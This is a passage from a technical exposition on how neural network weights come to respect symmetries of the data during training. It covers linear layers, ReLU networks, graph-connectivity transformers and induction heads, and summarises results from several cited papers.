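Ma and Sojoudi found a related problem in graph search. If every entry of the four matrices starts at the same constant, the deviations sector is zero in each matrix, and the part of the network that handles going back sits exactly at the corner of ReLU, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. Common software sets the slope there to 0, so in exact arithmetic that part never learns. Rounding errors or randomly drawn relabellings are enough to start it learning, but the direction it takes is then random. They avoid the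 problem by starting the diagonal entries of two matrices slightly above the rest, which keeps the permutation symmetry and moves the weights off the corner.

Most networks avoid such traps by starting from random weights. Those weights lie outside the commutant, so the induction has no first step.

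## Whether training reaches the blocks from random weights

A network that starts from random weights can reach block form only if training draws it there. Weights that start exactly in the commutant stay there during training, whether the loss rises or falls to either side, but weights that are pushed out return only if the loss rises. Random initial weights are far from the commutant, so the outcome depends on the shape of the loss around it.

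### A single linear layer

For one linear layer with squared error, the loss is a valley. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs, which is their covariance if their mean is zero, and let $C$ be the average of $yx^\top$, where $y$ is the target. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps) gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=C-W\Sigma.$$

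If the data are symmetric, replacing every $x$ by $gx$ and every $y$ by $gy$ leaves both averages unchanged, so $\Sigma$ and $C$ commute with the group. Now write $W=S+E$, where $S$ is the average of $gWg^{-1}$ over the group. $S$ lies in the commutant, and the off-block part $E$ averages to zero. Substituting gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(S+E)=(C-S\Sigma)-E\Sigma.$$

The bracket lies in the commutant. The term $E\Sigma$ averages to zero over the group, because $E$ does and $\Sigma$ commutes with every $g$. The two parts therefore evolve separately, and

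$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-E\Sigma,\qquad E(t)=E(0)\,e^{-\Sigma t}.$$

If $\Sigma$ has full rank, $E$ decays to zero from any starting point. The targets affect only $S$.

We can check this on the swap task, starting from the raw matrix $\operatorname{diag}(0.3,\,0)$, which favours the first coordinate. In sum and difference coordinates, all four entries of this matrix are 0.15. The loss there adds up the two examples, so $\Sigma=I$, which gives the shrinkage by a tenth per step noted earlier. After one step the matrix is

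$$\begin{pmatrix}0.435&0.135\\0.135&0.235\end{pmatrix}.$$

After 50 steps the off-block entries are about 0.0008, and the diagonal entries are 2.985 and 0.996, close to their limits of 3 and 1.

The decay fails in directions that the data never show. Suppose the only training example is the input $(1,1)$ with target $(3,3)$. This dataset has the swap symmetry, but it contains no differences. From the same start, gradient descent converges to

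$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0.15\\0&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight from the sum to the difference has become zero, while the weight from the difference to the sum still has its initial value. The layer fits its training data perfectly but is not in block form.

Weight decay removes such leftovers, but it can be slow. For a linear layer with squared error, *Flag Varieties* (2026) proves that weight decay of strength $\gamma$ shrinks the weights on unseen directions as $e^{-\gamma t}$, and that they persist without it. With $\gamma=0.01$ and step size 0.1, halving the leftover 0.15 takes about 700 steps.

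A stack of linear layers is harder to analyse. If one layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the product of the weight matrices has limited rank. The sum of two matrices of limited rank can exceed that limit, so the split into $S$ and $E$ no longer works. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) studies this case for squared error, cyclic groups, and outputs that the symmetry should leave unchanged. It assumes that the inputs span the whole space and that the training set is augmented with every transformed copy of each example. Under these assumptions, it shows that every critical point (where the gradient is zero) among the products of allowed rank is exactly invariant, and that all of them except the global optimum are saddles. The critical points are the same as for a network with the invariance built in. Replacing augmentation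 with a penalty on asymmetry creates extra critical points, which are also saddles.

### When the layers are nonlinear

In a network with hidden layers, the commutant depends on how the group acts on the hidden features. We call this the hidden action. Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, fix a hidden action in advance and split all the weights into an equivariant part $X$ and an off-block part $Y$. With augmented data, they find that

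$$\frac{dY}{dt}=-H(X)\,Y+\text{terms of order }\|Y\|^2,$$

where $H(X)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $X$. For a single linear layer, $H$ amounts to multiplication by $\Sigma$, which never has negative eigenvalues. In a nonlinear network, $H$ can have them, and off-block weights then grow along the corresponding directions. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that augmented training has the same equivariant critical points as training that forces the layers to be equivariant. However, they also construct examples in which such a point is a minimum for the constrained network and a saddle for the free one.

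$Y$ can grow just because we chose the wrong hidden action. Suppose the task is to output $|x_1-x_2|$, which does not change under the swap, and we choose the hidden action that leaves every hidden neuron unchanged. If the first-layer weights are equivariant under this action, each hidden neuron depends only on the sum $x_1+x_2$. Since $|x_1-x_2|$ is not a function of that sum, training has to leave the commutant to succeed. Two hidden neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ solve the task, because their outputs add up to $|x_1-x_2|$. Swapping the inputs exchanges the two neurons' outputs, so the weights are equivariant under the hidden action that exchanges these neurons.

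A penalty on $Y$ can overcome the negative curvature. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, add $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|Y\|^2$ to the augmented loss and prove that, for any starting distance from the commutant, a large enough $\gamma$ makes $Y$ decay exponentially to zero. They assume exact augmentation, gradient flow, a nonnegative loss, a lower bound $\sigma$, possibly negative, on the curvature in the off-block directions, and a uniform bound on the third derivatives. The architecture must also be compatible with the symmetry. For 90-degree image rotations, for example, it is enough that rotating any filter the layer can hold gives another filter it can hold.

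The proof is short. Gradient flow never increases the total loss, so the penalty can never exceed the initial total loss, and $\|Y\|$ stays below some constant $b$. Together with the bounds on the derivatives, this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|Y\|^2\le-(\gamma+\sigma-cb)\,\|Y\|^2,$$

where $c$ comes from the bound on the third derivatives. As $\gamma$ grows, $b$ falls towards the initial size of $Y$, so a large enough $\gamma$ makes the bracket positive.

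This argument requires augmentation. Without it, the gradient at equivariant weights usually has an off-block component, which pushes the weights out of the commutant. The penalty can balance this push only at some nonzero $Y$. Nordenfors and Flinth tested training with and without augmentation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 90-degree rotations as the group. They added random noise to the equivariant weights of small convolutional networks (networks that slide the same small filters across the whole image), then trained them for ten passes over the data with four values of $\gamma$. At $\gamma=100$, the weights stayed near the commutant in both cases. At $\gamma=1$, the augmented networks stayed close, but those without augmentation drifted considerably. At $\gamma=0.0001$, the augmented networks drifted too.

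These networks started near the commutant, so the experiment does not test a fully random start. The penalty also requires knowing the group and choosing a hidden action, which nobody does in ordinary training. Ordinary weight decay adds the same term $-\gamma Y$ to the equation for $Y$, but it also shrinks the useful blocks. A value of $\gamma$ large enough to guarantee convergence might therefore erase what the network has learned.

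Small batches keep $Y$ from settling at zero even when the loss pulls it there. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, approximate the loss near an equivariant minimum by a quadratic function and the sampling error by random noise of constant size. The equivariant and off-block parts then evolve independently. The initial $Y$ decays, but noise keeps adding new off-block weights, so $Y$ fluctuates around zero. Averaging the weights over $T$ widely spaced points in the run reduces the off-block part of the expected loss by a factor of about $T$. The predicted effect of noise agrees with an experiment in which Nordenfors and colleagues trained networks in equivariant form and then removed the constraint. With full-batch gradient descent on augmented data, the distance from the commutant was about $10^{-7}$ after 50 passes. With batches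 of 25 or 100 it levelled off near $10^{-3}$, and with single examples the weights drifted far from the commutant.

### Does symmetric data create conserved quantities?

A conserved quantity, which is a function of the weights that gradient flow never changes, could also keep randomly initialized weights from reaching block form. If its initial value differs from its value at every equivariant set of weights, training can't reach any of them. Many architectures have conserved quantities regardless of the training data. Gallev and colleagues examine whether restricting training to symmetric data creates more.

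Training from random weights generically does not reach the blocks for finite groups and many classification losses. The theorem covers margin losses, which depend only on the inner product of the output and the target, when that dependence is analytic (given by a power series) but not polynomial, as in the logistic loss. It also assumes that the network is not already symmetric. More precisely, if we transform a typical input by a group element $g$, apply the network, and undo the transformation on the output, the result must be nonzero, and the results for different $g$ must differ by more than a sign. Gallev and colleagues expect a standard random initialization to satisfy this almost surely.

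The proof of the theorem expresses the gradient on an augmented example as a sum with one term for each group element. A non-polynomial loss has infinitely many nonzero Taylor coefficients, which give enough independent equations to recover each term from such sums. Symmetric datasets can therefore push the weights in as many directions as arbitrary datasets can, and any quantity conserved for all symmetric data is also conserved for all data.

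Squared error contains only linear and quadratic terms in the output, and averaging these over the group can eliminate directions. In the simplest example, a layer with weights $(w_1,w_2,w_3)$ maps three numbers to one, and cyclic shifts of the inputs should not change the output. The equivariant part of the weights is their mean, and the off-block part is the vector of deviations from the mean. Under augmented training the deviations shrink without changing direction, so the ratio

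$$\frac{w_1-w_2}{w_1+w_2-2w_3}$$

stays constant. For instance, the weights $(2,1,0)$ could become $(4.5,4,3.5)$, and the ratio would be $1/3$ both times. In six test runs with augmentation, it stayed constant almost to machine precision.

This conserved quantity does not prevent convergence to block form. The deviations go to zero as long as the inputs have any, and the ratio is undefined once they reach zero. The theorem for margin losses removes one possible obstacle to convergence but does not establish it. Even with no conserved quantity, training could settle in a minimum without block form. The theorem also concerns only quantities conserved on *every* symmetric dataset, so training on a particular dataset may still conserve others.

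Conserved quantities can also make part of the final weights depend on the random initialization. Gallev and colleagues study an attention layer without softmax, trained with squared error on tokens augmented by all rotations and reflections, which leave the labels unchanged. They prove that the column space of the layer's query, key and value matrices, placed side by side, does not change during training. In their test, this column space is a three-dimensional subspace of an eight-dimensional space. With finitely many sampled rotations, it stays approximately where the initialization put it.

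### Symmetric functions with asymmetric weights

Training can produce a symmetric function without putting the weights in block form for the hidden action we expected. An extreme case is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of many networks trained from different random starts. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance in each layer, then replacing $W$ by $gWg^{-1}$ leaves their distribution unchanged for any orthogonal action. Huang and colleagues prove that training with data augmentation preserves this property, so the average over infinitely many networks is exactly equivariant throughout training. The individual networks need not be equivariant, so we can't infer from an ensemble's symmetry whether any one network's weights are in block form.

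In a single network, the factors of a product can be scrambled. If a network computes $W_2W_1x$, we can replace $W_1$ by $AW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2A^{-1}$ for any invertible $A$ without changing the output. The solution of the swap task, for example, factors as

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product commutes with the swap and neither factor does.

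But $W_1$ is still equivariant in a trivial sense. If $W_1$ is invertible, we can define the hidden action to be $W_1\rho(g)W_1^{-1}$, and then $W_1\rho(g)=\big(W_1\rho(g)W_1^{-1}\big)W_1$ holds automatically. In the example, the swap acts on the hidden features as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose square is the identity, and both factors are equivariant under this action. The same construction works for every invertible $W_1$, including random ones. Equivariance of a linear layer is therefore informative only if something restricts the hidden action.

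Gradient flow does not unscramble the factors by itself. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2W_1$. Then $dW_1/dt=-W_2^\top G$ and $dW_2/dt=-GW_1^\top$, and it follows that

$$D=W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$$

never changes, whatever the data. If both factors were equivariant under an orthogonal hidden action, $D$ would commute with that action. For random initial weights, $D$ almost never commutes with an action chosen in advance (unless that action only multiplies all the features by 1 or $-1$). The factors therefore can't reach block form for such an action, even if their product does. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ removes this obstacle, because $D$ then shrinks as $e^{-2\gamma t}$.

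### How activations restrict the hidden action

Nonlinear activations leave much less freedom. An activation permits a matrix $A$ if applying $A$ before the activation has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix $B$ after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out the permitted matrices for several activations, including tanh, an S-shaped activation that is symmetric about zero.

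| Activation | Permitted matrices |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | All invertible matrices |
| Sigmoid | Permutations of the neurons |
| Tanh | Permutations, with sign flips |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | Permutations, with positive rescaling |
| Powers $x^m$ with $m\ge2$ | Permutations, with any nonzero rescaling |

For ReLU, this follows from where the functions bend. $B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ bends only where a coordinate of $x$ is zero, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)$ bends where a coordinate of $Ax$ is zero. The two functions can be equal only if each row of $A$ has a single nonzero entry. That entry must be positive, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is not a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

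Godfrey and colleagues multiplied one layer's weights in an image classifier by either a permitted matrix or a random rotation, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost much less accuracy with the permitted matrix.

For a finite group, we can rescale the neurons so that a hidden action compatible with ReLU becomes a pure permutation, which limits the irreps that can appear. Under mirroring, a neuron that stays in place contributes one unchanging feature, and a pair of neurons that swap places contributes one unchanging feature (their sum) and one that changes sign (their difference). So sign-changing features cannot outnumber unchanging ones, which fits the earlier finding that image classifiers often learn more of the unchanging kind.

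With the hidden action restricted in this way, symmetry of the function can force symmetry of the weights. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, prove it for $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$ with square, invertible weight matrices. If the whole function is equivariant, cancelling $W_1$ and $W_2$ leaves

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1\rho_1(g)W_1^{-1}z\big)=W_2^{-1}\rho_2(g)W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$

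where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the actions on the input and the output. The two matrices in this equation must then be the same permutation with positive rescaling, and both layers are equivariant under it.

Without invertible weight matrices, a network can be invariant even though its layers are not equivariant. Bökman and Kahl give the example $W_1=(1\;\;0)$ and $W_2=0$. The output is always zero, so swapping the two inputs doesn't change it, but no action on the hidden layer makes $W_1$ equivariant. Setting the one hidden neuron's incoming weights to zero makes $W_1$ equivariant without changing the output.

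Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, extend the result to deep networks. Their main assumption is identifiability, meaning that two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by permitted transformations of the hidden layers, and that these transformations are unique. If a network's function is equivariant, transforming its input by $g$ and undoing the transformation on its output leaves the function unchanged. Absorbing these two operations into the first and last weight matrices gives a second set of weights for the same function. By identifiability, the two sets differ by a permitted transformation $k_i(g)$ at each hidden layer $i$. Comparing the sets layer by layer shows that transforming a layer's input by $k_{i-1}(g)$ transforms its output by $k_i(g)$. Uniqueness gives $k_i(gh)=k_i(g)k_i(h)$,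 so each $k_i$ is a group representation and every layer is equivariant.

Neurons that do nothing or duplicate others break identifiability. The theorem handles networks with such neurons by reducing them to smaller ones, which may first require setting weights that have no effect to zero. Earlier work established the required property for tanh, for a broad family of sigmoid-like activations, for sufficiently high powers, and for linear networks with equal hidden widths. Whether it holds for deep ReLU networks remains open. One obstruction is the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$, which lets a pair of neurons pass a signal through unchanged. The theorem also does not cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in transformers.

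The obstruction appears in trained networks. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, and in the second half of training added a penalty for treating mirrored images differently. With tanh, many first-layer filters were either mirror-symmetric or had a mirrored twin, sometimes with its sign reversed, as the table allows. A linear map fitted to the first-layer features predicted the effect of mirroring with a median error of 3 per cent. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity, the error was 40 per cent, and many filters came in pairs of opposite sign. The error fell to 11 per cent after the next linear layer, which can recombine such pairs.

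The theorem doesn't cover how training reaches a symmetric function, or which hidden action it produces. For convolutional networks trained on mirrored images, Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most runs end near an equivariant set of weights. They start from an existing conjecture that two networks trained separately on the same data usually become similar once we reorder the neurons of one. If we mirror all the initial filters and all the training images, we get an equally likely run, which ends in the mirrored version of the same network. So if the existing conjecture holds, reordering the channels of a network should bring it close to its own mirror image, which is nearly the condition for equivariance.

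To measure how close a network is to equivariance, they average its weights with those of its mirrored and reordered copy and record the relative loss of accuracy. A perfectly equivariant network would lose no accuracy. VGG11 networks, a standard convolutional design, lost 4.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 after training with mirrored images and 5.0 per cent after training without them. A small gap is expected because everyday photographs are nearly mirror-symmetric as a collection. When training also penalised differences between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, the loss fell to 0.2 per cent. ResNet50 networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs lost 3 to 4 percentage points, whereas earlier work found a loss of 20 points from merging two separately trained ones. Networks trained without labels lost between 8 and 17 per cent, although their training also rewarded them for ignoring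 mirroring.

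## Attention weights that split into parts with different jobs

In an ordinary trained network, we have to estimate how the hidden features change when the input is transformed. In some simplified attention models, we know this in advance because each layer writes its output into new coordinates and training adjusts only the attention scores and the final readout. We can then read the matrices $M_\lambda$ directly and work out what each one does.

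### Connectivity in a relabelled graph

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, train transformers to decide which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph have a path between them. The input is an $n$ by $n$ matrix $G$ with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and 1s on the diagonal. In their main model, the Disentangled Transformer, the token for node $i$ is row $i$ of $[\,I\;\;G\,]$. Its first half marks the node itself and its second half marks its neighbours. If $h$ is the matrix of all tokens, a layer with weight matrix $W$ computes

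$$\tfrac1n\,\mathrm{ReLU}(hWh^\top)\,h$$

and appends the result to $h$, which doubles the width. This is attention without softmax. After the last layer, the model adds up all the $n$ by $n$ pieces of $h$ and answers "connected" for every pair of nodes with a positive entry.

Renumbering the nodes with a permutation matrix $P$ changes each piece $X$ of $h$ into $PXP^\top$. Ye and colleagues prove that if a layer with nonnegative weights respects this action, every $n$ by $n$ piece of $W$ commutes with all permutations. With nonnegative numbers the ReLU never changes anything, so the layer is a polynomial in $h$, and it is enough to test inputs with two nonzero entries. As in the graph-search model described earlier, each piece then has one value on its diagonal and one value everywhere else. It is a multiple of $I$ plus a multiple of the all-ones matrix $J$. If we collect these multiples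 in two small matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$W=A\otimes I+B\otimes J.$$

For one layer and eight nodes, $W$ is 16 by 16 while $A$ and $B$ are 2 by 2, so 8 numbers replace 256.

The sectors follow from what $J$ does to a vector with one entry per node. It multiplies a uniform vector by $n$ and sends any vector whose entries sum to zero to zero. In sector coordinates, the weight matrix is therefore

$$(A+nB)\;\oplus\;(A\otimes I_{n-1}).$$

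The mixing matrix for uniform vectors is $A+nB$, and the one for vectors that sum to zero is $A$.

### Matrix powers and degree counts

Ye and colleagues call $A\otimes I$ the algorithmic channel and $B\otimes J$ the heuristic channel. The algorithm is matrix powering. The entry of $G^k$ for two nodes counts the $k$-step walks between them. The 1s on the diagonal of $G$ let a walk stay at a node for a step, so the entry is positive exactly when the nodes are at most $k$ steps apart.

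If $A$ is the identity and $B$ is zero, the first layer's scores are $hh^\top=I+G^2$, and multiplying them by $h$ gives powers up to $G^3$. Each further layer triples the highest power. Two nodes attend to each other if their stored neighbourhoods overlap, which doubles the reach. Each node then copies the other's neighbourhood, which brings the reach to three times its previous value. A model with $L$ layers is therefore correct on every graph whose diameter, the largest distance between two connected nodes, is at most $3^L$.

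Ye and colleagues show that, when graphs have enough nodes, every $L$-layer model with nonnegative weights fails on some graph of diameter $3^L+1$. If some layer gives a positive score to two nodes with no path between them, we can place the subgraph responsible beside a long path, and the model still gives its wrong answer. If no layer does this, information travels at most $3^L$ steps, so the model misses the connection between the two ends of a long path.

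The heuristic channel scores two nodes by the product of their degrees. Since $J$ is a column of ones times a row of ones, $GJG=dd^\top$, where $d$ lists the degree of each node (its number of neighbours, plus one for itself). In dense random graphs, two nodes of high degree usually have a path between them, so a high score is a good guess that they are connected. But if four nodes are joined in two separate pairs, every degree is 2, so every pair of nodes scores 4, including those with no path between them. The algorithm's term $G^2$ scores 2 for nodes in the same joined pair and 0 for nodes in different ones.

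The channels don't match the two sectors, because $B\otimes J$ lies entirely in the uniform sector but $A\otimes I$ has a part in both. The pure algorithm needs the two sectors' mixing matrices to be equal, and the heuristic is whatever excess the uniform sector's matrix has over the other. So an analyst who deleted the uniform sector to remove the heuristic would also break the algorithm. For example, in a path of three nodes, with one layer, $A=I$ and $B=0$, the pair of end nodes scores 1 because they share a neighbour, and the model correctly connects them. Deleting the uniform sector replaces $I$ by $I-J/3$ in each diagonal piece. The score for the end nodes drops to $-2/3$, ReLU sets every score between different nodes to zero, and the model outputs "not connected".

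### Which channel grows in training

An ordinary two-layer transformer, trained on a billion random 20-node graphs, was almost always right on new graphs of the same kind. It got almost no graph entirely right when the graph consisted of two separate ten-node chains, or two separate ten-node groups in which every node was directly connected to every other. Nodes in the same chain are at most nine steps apart, a distance two layers can handle, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

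Ye and colleagues explain it with the gradient for $B$. In their analysis, the output $z$ for a pair of nodes gives a probability $\phi=1-e^{-az}$ that they are connected, where $a>0$ is a constant. Increasing $B$ can only raise the outputs. As an output rises, the loss increases at rate $a$ for a disconnected pair and decreases at rate $a(1-\phi)/\phi$ for a connected pair. If their outputs rise equally, one connected pair balances nine disconnected pairs when $\phi=0.1$, but it takes 99 connected pairs to balance one disconnected pair when $\phi=0.99$. So $B$ should grow early in training, while the model's predictions are all still uncertain, and shrink once the model has learned the easy connections.

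Connected pairs more than $3^L$ steps apart interfere with this. The algorithmic channel alone outputs zero for them however large $A$ becomes, so they keep pushing $B$ up. If the training data contain many such pairs, the degree count remains.

Ye and colleagues prove that, for training that starts in block form with nonnegative weights and weight decay, $B=0$ at every limit point where the disconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones. This condition is hard to check in advance because it amounts to requiring that the loss rises with $B$ at the trained weights, so we need the experiments, rather than the theorem, to tell which datasets will satisfy it.

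The cleanest example uses a single layer, 4,096 random eight-node graphs and full-batch gradient descent. The 16 by 16 weight matrix starts out random, and on average only about 3 per cent of such a matrix's squared Frobenius norm lies in the commutant. Training brought the matrix close to the commutant's form, $A\otimes I+B\otimes J$. The gradient argument for symmetric data does not cover this result, because the initial weights are not symmetric. The dataset is not exactly symmetric either, since a single eight-node graph can have up to 40,320 relabellings, more than the number of graphs in the dataset. Deeper models that started from random weights also approached this form, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

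Ye and colleagues track the two channels by finding the matrix of this form closest to $W$. They calculate each part's share by dividing its inner product with $W$ by the squared norm of $W$. Both shares rose for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps. The $I$ share then kept rising while the $J$ share fell, as expected from the gradient argument.

These shares are hard to interpret separately because $I$ and $J$ are not orthogonal, so each share includes a cross term. Only their sum has a simple meaning. It is the symmetric share of $W$, the fraction of its squared size that lies in the commutant. Suppose there are eight nodes and $A$ and $B$ are the single numbers 1 and $b$. An $I$ share of 90 per cent then corresponds to $b\approx0.075$. The uniform sector has the factor $1+8b\approx1.6$, where the pure algorithm would have 1, so this sector is 60 per cent too strong despite the high $I$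 share.

When Ye and colleagues mixed in different proportions of graphs with diameters above the limit, the trained model still answered perfectly on two-chain graphs despite a small $J$ part, as long as the $I$ share was above roughly 90 per cent. In the theory, any positive $B$ makes the final answer wrong because it gives a positive score between separate components. But the experiments did not force the weights to be nonnegative, so negative weights could cancel a small $J$ part.

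Restricting the training data worked better than tolerating the noise. With only graphs of diameter at most 3, the one-layer model's $I$ share rose to nearly 100 per cent and the $J$ share never grew. But the cut-off has to be at the model's limit of 3. With diameters up to 2, the model handled the shorter test chains but failed on the longer ones, and with diameters up to 4 it did poorly on both.

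The same remedy helped the ordinary two-layer transformer. After training on graphs of diameter at most 9, it generalised to the two chains of ten nodes and improved on the two fully linked groups. Like the simplified model, it was reliable up to a distance of 9. In an ordinary transformer, the input, value and output matrices are also trained, so we do not know its hidden action and cannot look for $A$ and $B$ in its weights. The evidence that it uses matrix powers comes from its behaviour, specifically where it fails and which training data fix those failures.

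### Elementary actions for recalling earlier text

Relabelling has a similar effect on the vocabulary of a language task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier 19-parameter analysis of induction heads to a family of tasks. The input is a list of short blocks of tokens, such as "ab, gh, a", and the model has to predict the next token. It can find the earlier "a" and copy what followed, or it can rely on memory, because each common token usually appears with one fixed partner. Rare tokens have no fixed partner and get new random vectors in every sequence, so the model cannot memorise them.

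The data look the same after any permutation of the common tokens that keeps partners together. A matrix that commutes with all of these permutations has one value on the diagonal, one for each token's partner and one everywhere else:

$$aI+cC+bJ,$$

where $C$ exchanges partners. With $V$ common tokens there are three sectors. Uniform vectors have the factor $a+c+Vb$. Vectors that are equal within each pair and sum to zero have $a+c$. Vectors with opposite entries within each pair have $a-c$. Again the parts with a simple job are not the sectors. $I$ looks for the same token and $C$ looks for its partner, and each of them acts in every sector.

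The other symmetry comes from positions. Each block starts at a random offset, and shifting the offset rotates the planes that contain the position features. The weights among position features must be combinations of the identity and powers of $M$, the matrix that maps each position to the one before it. $M$ rotates each plane by a fixed angle, so it is generally not a multiple of the identity on that plane, as in the quarter-turn example. A shift by half a turn reverses the sign of every position feature but does not change the tokens, so the weights between tokens and positions are zero.

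For blocks of two tokens, this leaves four elementary actions, $I$ and $C$ on tokens and $I$ and $M$ on positions. Musat and colleagues combine them for a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each:

- The first layer can use the four actions as they are.
- In the second layer, the token that looks for information and the tokens it searches can each use either the original features or the copy that the first head wrote. This gives $2\times4\times2=16$ actions.
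- The output layer can apply $I$ or $C$ to the original token or to any of three copies, which gives 8 actions.

The total is 28 numbers. In the test model, which is 128 features wide, they specify about 49,000 weights. Training with the exact expected gradient stays inside this 28-dimensional space if it starts there.

### What happens to the all-ones matrix

The count of 28 leaves out $J$, which the token symmetry allows. Musat and colleagues remove it by assuming that the common tokens' vectors sum to zero, which makes the $J$ term zero. But they also assume that these vectors are orthogonal, and nonzero vectors cannot satisfy both conditions. If the sum is zero, its inner product with any of the vectors is zero, yet orthogonality makes that product the vector's squared length. Elsewhere in the proof they argue only that the coefficient of $J$ is approximately zero.

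We can repair this step by looking at the sectors. Suppose each common token has its own one-hot vector. Then $J$ adds the same amount to every attention score in a softmax, which doesn't change the output. The loss therefore does not depend on the uniform sector, and the gradient there is exactly zero. If the token weights start at zero, they remain a combination of $I-J/V$ and $C-J/V$. With 16 common tokens, each unit of $I$ comes with $-1/16$ in every entry. The space with two token actions is therefore right if we use these centred versions of $I$ and $C$. Subtracting the mean from the token vectors has the same effect, although the vectors are then only nearly orthogonal.

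This also explains why $J$ matters for graphs, where it adds the product of two nodes' degrees. That product differs from node to node, and the simplified graph model has no softmax.

### Four coordinates that do the work

Musat and colleagues trained the two-layer model on lists of four token pairs followed by a query, with 16 common and 64 rare tokens. Of the 28 coordinates, only four grew appreciably:

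- $\alpha$, the coefficient of $M$ in the first layer, makes each token attend to the previous one and copy it.
- $\beta$ makes the query in the second layer attend to tokens whose copied predecessor matches it.
- $\gamma$ makes the output layer read out the token that the second layer retrieved.
- $\delta$, the coefficient of $C$ in the output layer, predicts the query's memorised partner.

The first three form an induction head, and $\delta$ is a lookup table. To check this, Musat and colleagues deleted all but a few chosen coordinates from the trained model. They then tested it on sequences of rare tokens, where the answer is only in the context, and on sequences of common tokens, where the context lacks the answer.

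| Coordinates kept | Accuracy from context | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| $\alpha,\beta,\gamma$ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| $\alpha,\beta$ | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| $\alpha,\gamma$ | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| $\beta,\gamma$ | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The induction head needs all three of its parts. It is more surprising that the whole model scores low when it has to answer from memory, since $\delta$ alone is almost perfect. The model contains the lookup table, but the rest of the model overrides it, apparently by copying something from the context even when the answer is missing. Finding a coordinate in the weights therefore does not show that it determines the output.

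When Musat and colleagues reset all but four coordinates to zero after every training step, those four developed much as they did in the full model.

### How memory slows down the induction head

The lookup table forms first, and it then removes most of the reason to learn the induction head on the examples it already answers. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries that are rare tokens, and $f_v$ the fraction of common queries for which the correct answer is not the usual partner. Once $\delta$ is large, Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient for the induction head shrinks to about

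$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

times its value without the lookup table. This is simply the fraction of queries that the lookup table gets wrong or cannot answer. If 10 per cent of queries are rare and 20 per cent of the common ones have an unusual answer, the factor is $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$, so the induction head receives a little over a quarter of the gradient. In the run behind the table, tokens were rare with probability 0.9 and common tokens always had their usual partner. The factor was 0.9, and the lookup table cost the induction head little.

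The formula assumes that the vocabulary is large and that the query's usual partner does not turn up elsewhere in the context by chance. If the second assumption fails, the formula has an extra error of order $n(1-f_r)/V$, where $n$ is the number of blocks. With four blocks, 16 common tokens and 10 per cent rare queries, this error is about 0.23, nearly as large as the factor itself. In models this small, the formula gives the direction of the data's effect but not a reliable estimate of its size.

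Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long list, the gradient for the induction head is about $b$ times as large.

In a three-layer model, any two layers can form the head, so there are three possible versions. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such models, restricted to seven coordinates, and varied the initial size of two of those coordinates. The head that formed was not always the one whose own parts started largest. For instance, a large initial value of a coordinate that belongs only to the head in layers 1 and 2 helped the head in layers 1 and 3. The symmetry allows all three heads equally, so we can't predict from the block form alone which one training will produce.

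### Finding circuits by projection

The same coordinates can describe a model after ordinary training. Musat and colleagues trained a five-layer model to follow a chain of two associations, so that "ab" and "bc" in the context lead from "a" to "c". They then projected its weights onto the elementary actions and removed the actions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal raised the loss least. They stopped when any further removal would have pushed the loss above a set limit. By the same count as before, such a model has 1,428 actions to search through, compared with millions of weights.

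The result was a chain of attention steps that solves the task, plus a few actions that slightly improve accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. Methods that keep or delete whole attention heads would miss these extra actions, because they occur in the same heads as the main steps. The projection also has a limitation: before the search begins, it removes anything the model computes with weights outside the chosen space, so the projected model's loss needs checking first.

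How far this carries over to real language models depends on the assumptions behind the 28 coordinates:

- Each head's value and output weights are fixed and write into a space that nothing else uses. With one head per layer, the width doubles at every layer. At the scale of the test models, 12 layers would need a width of 131,072. Musat and colleagues sketch how to allow trained value weights but do not prove it.
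- The key and query matrices are merged into one.
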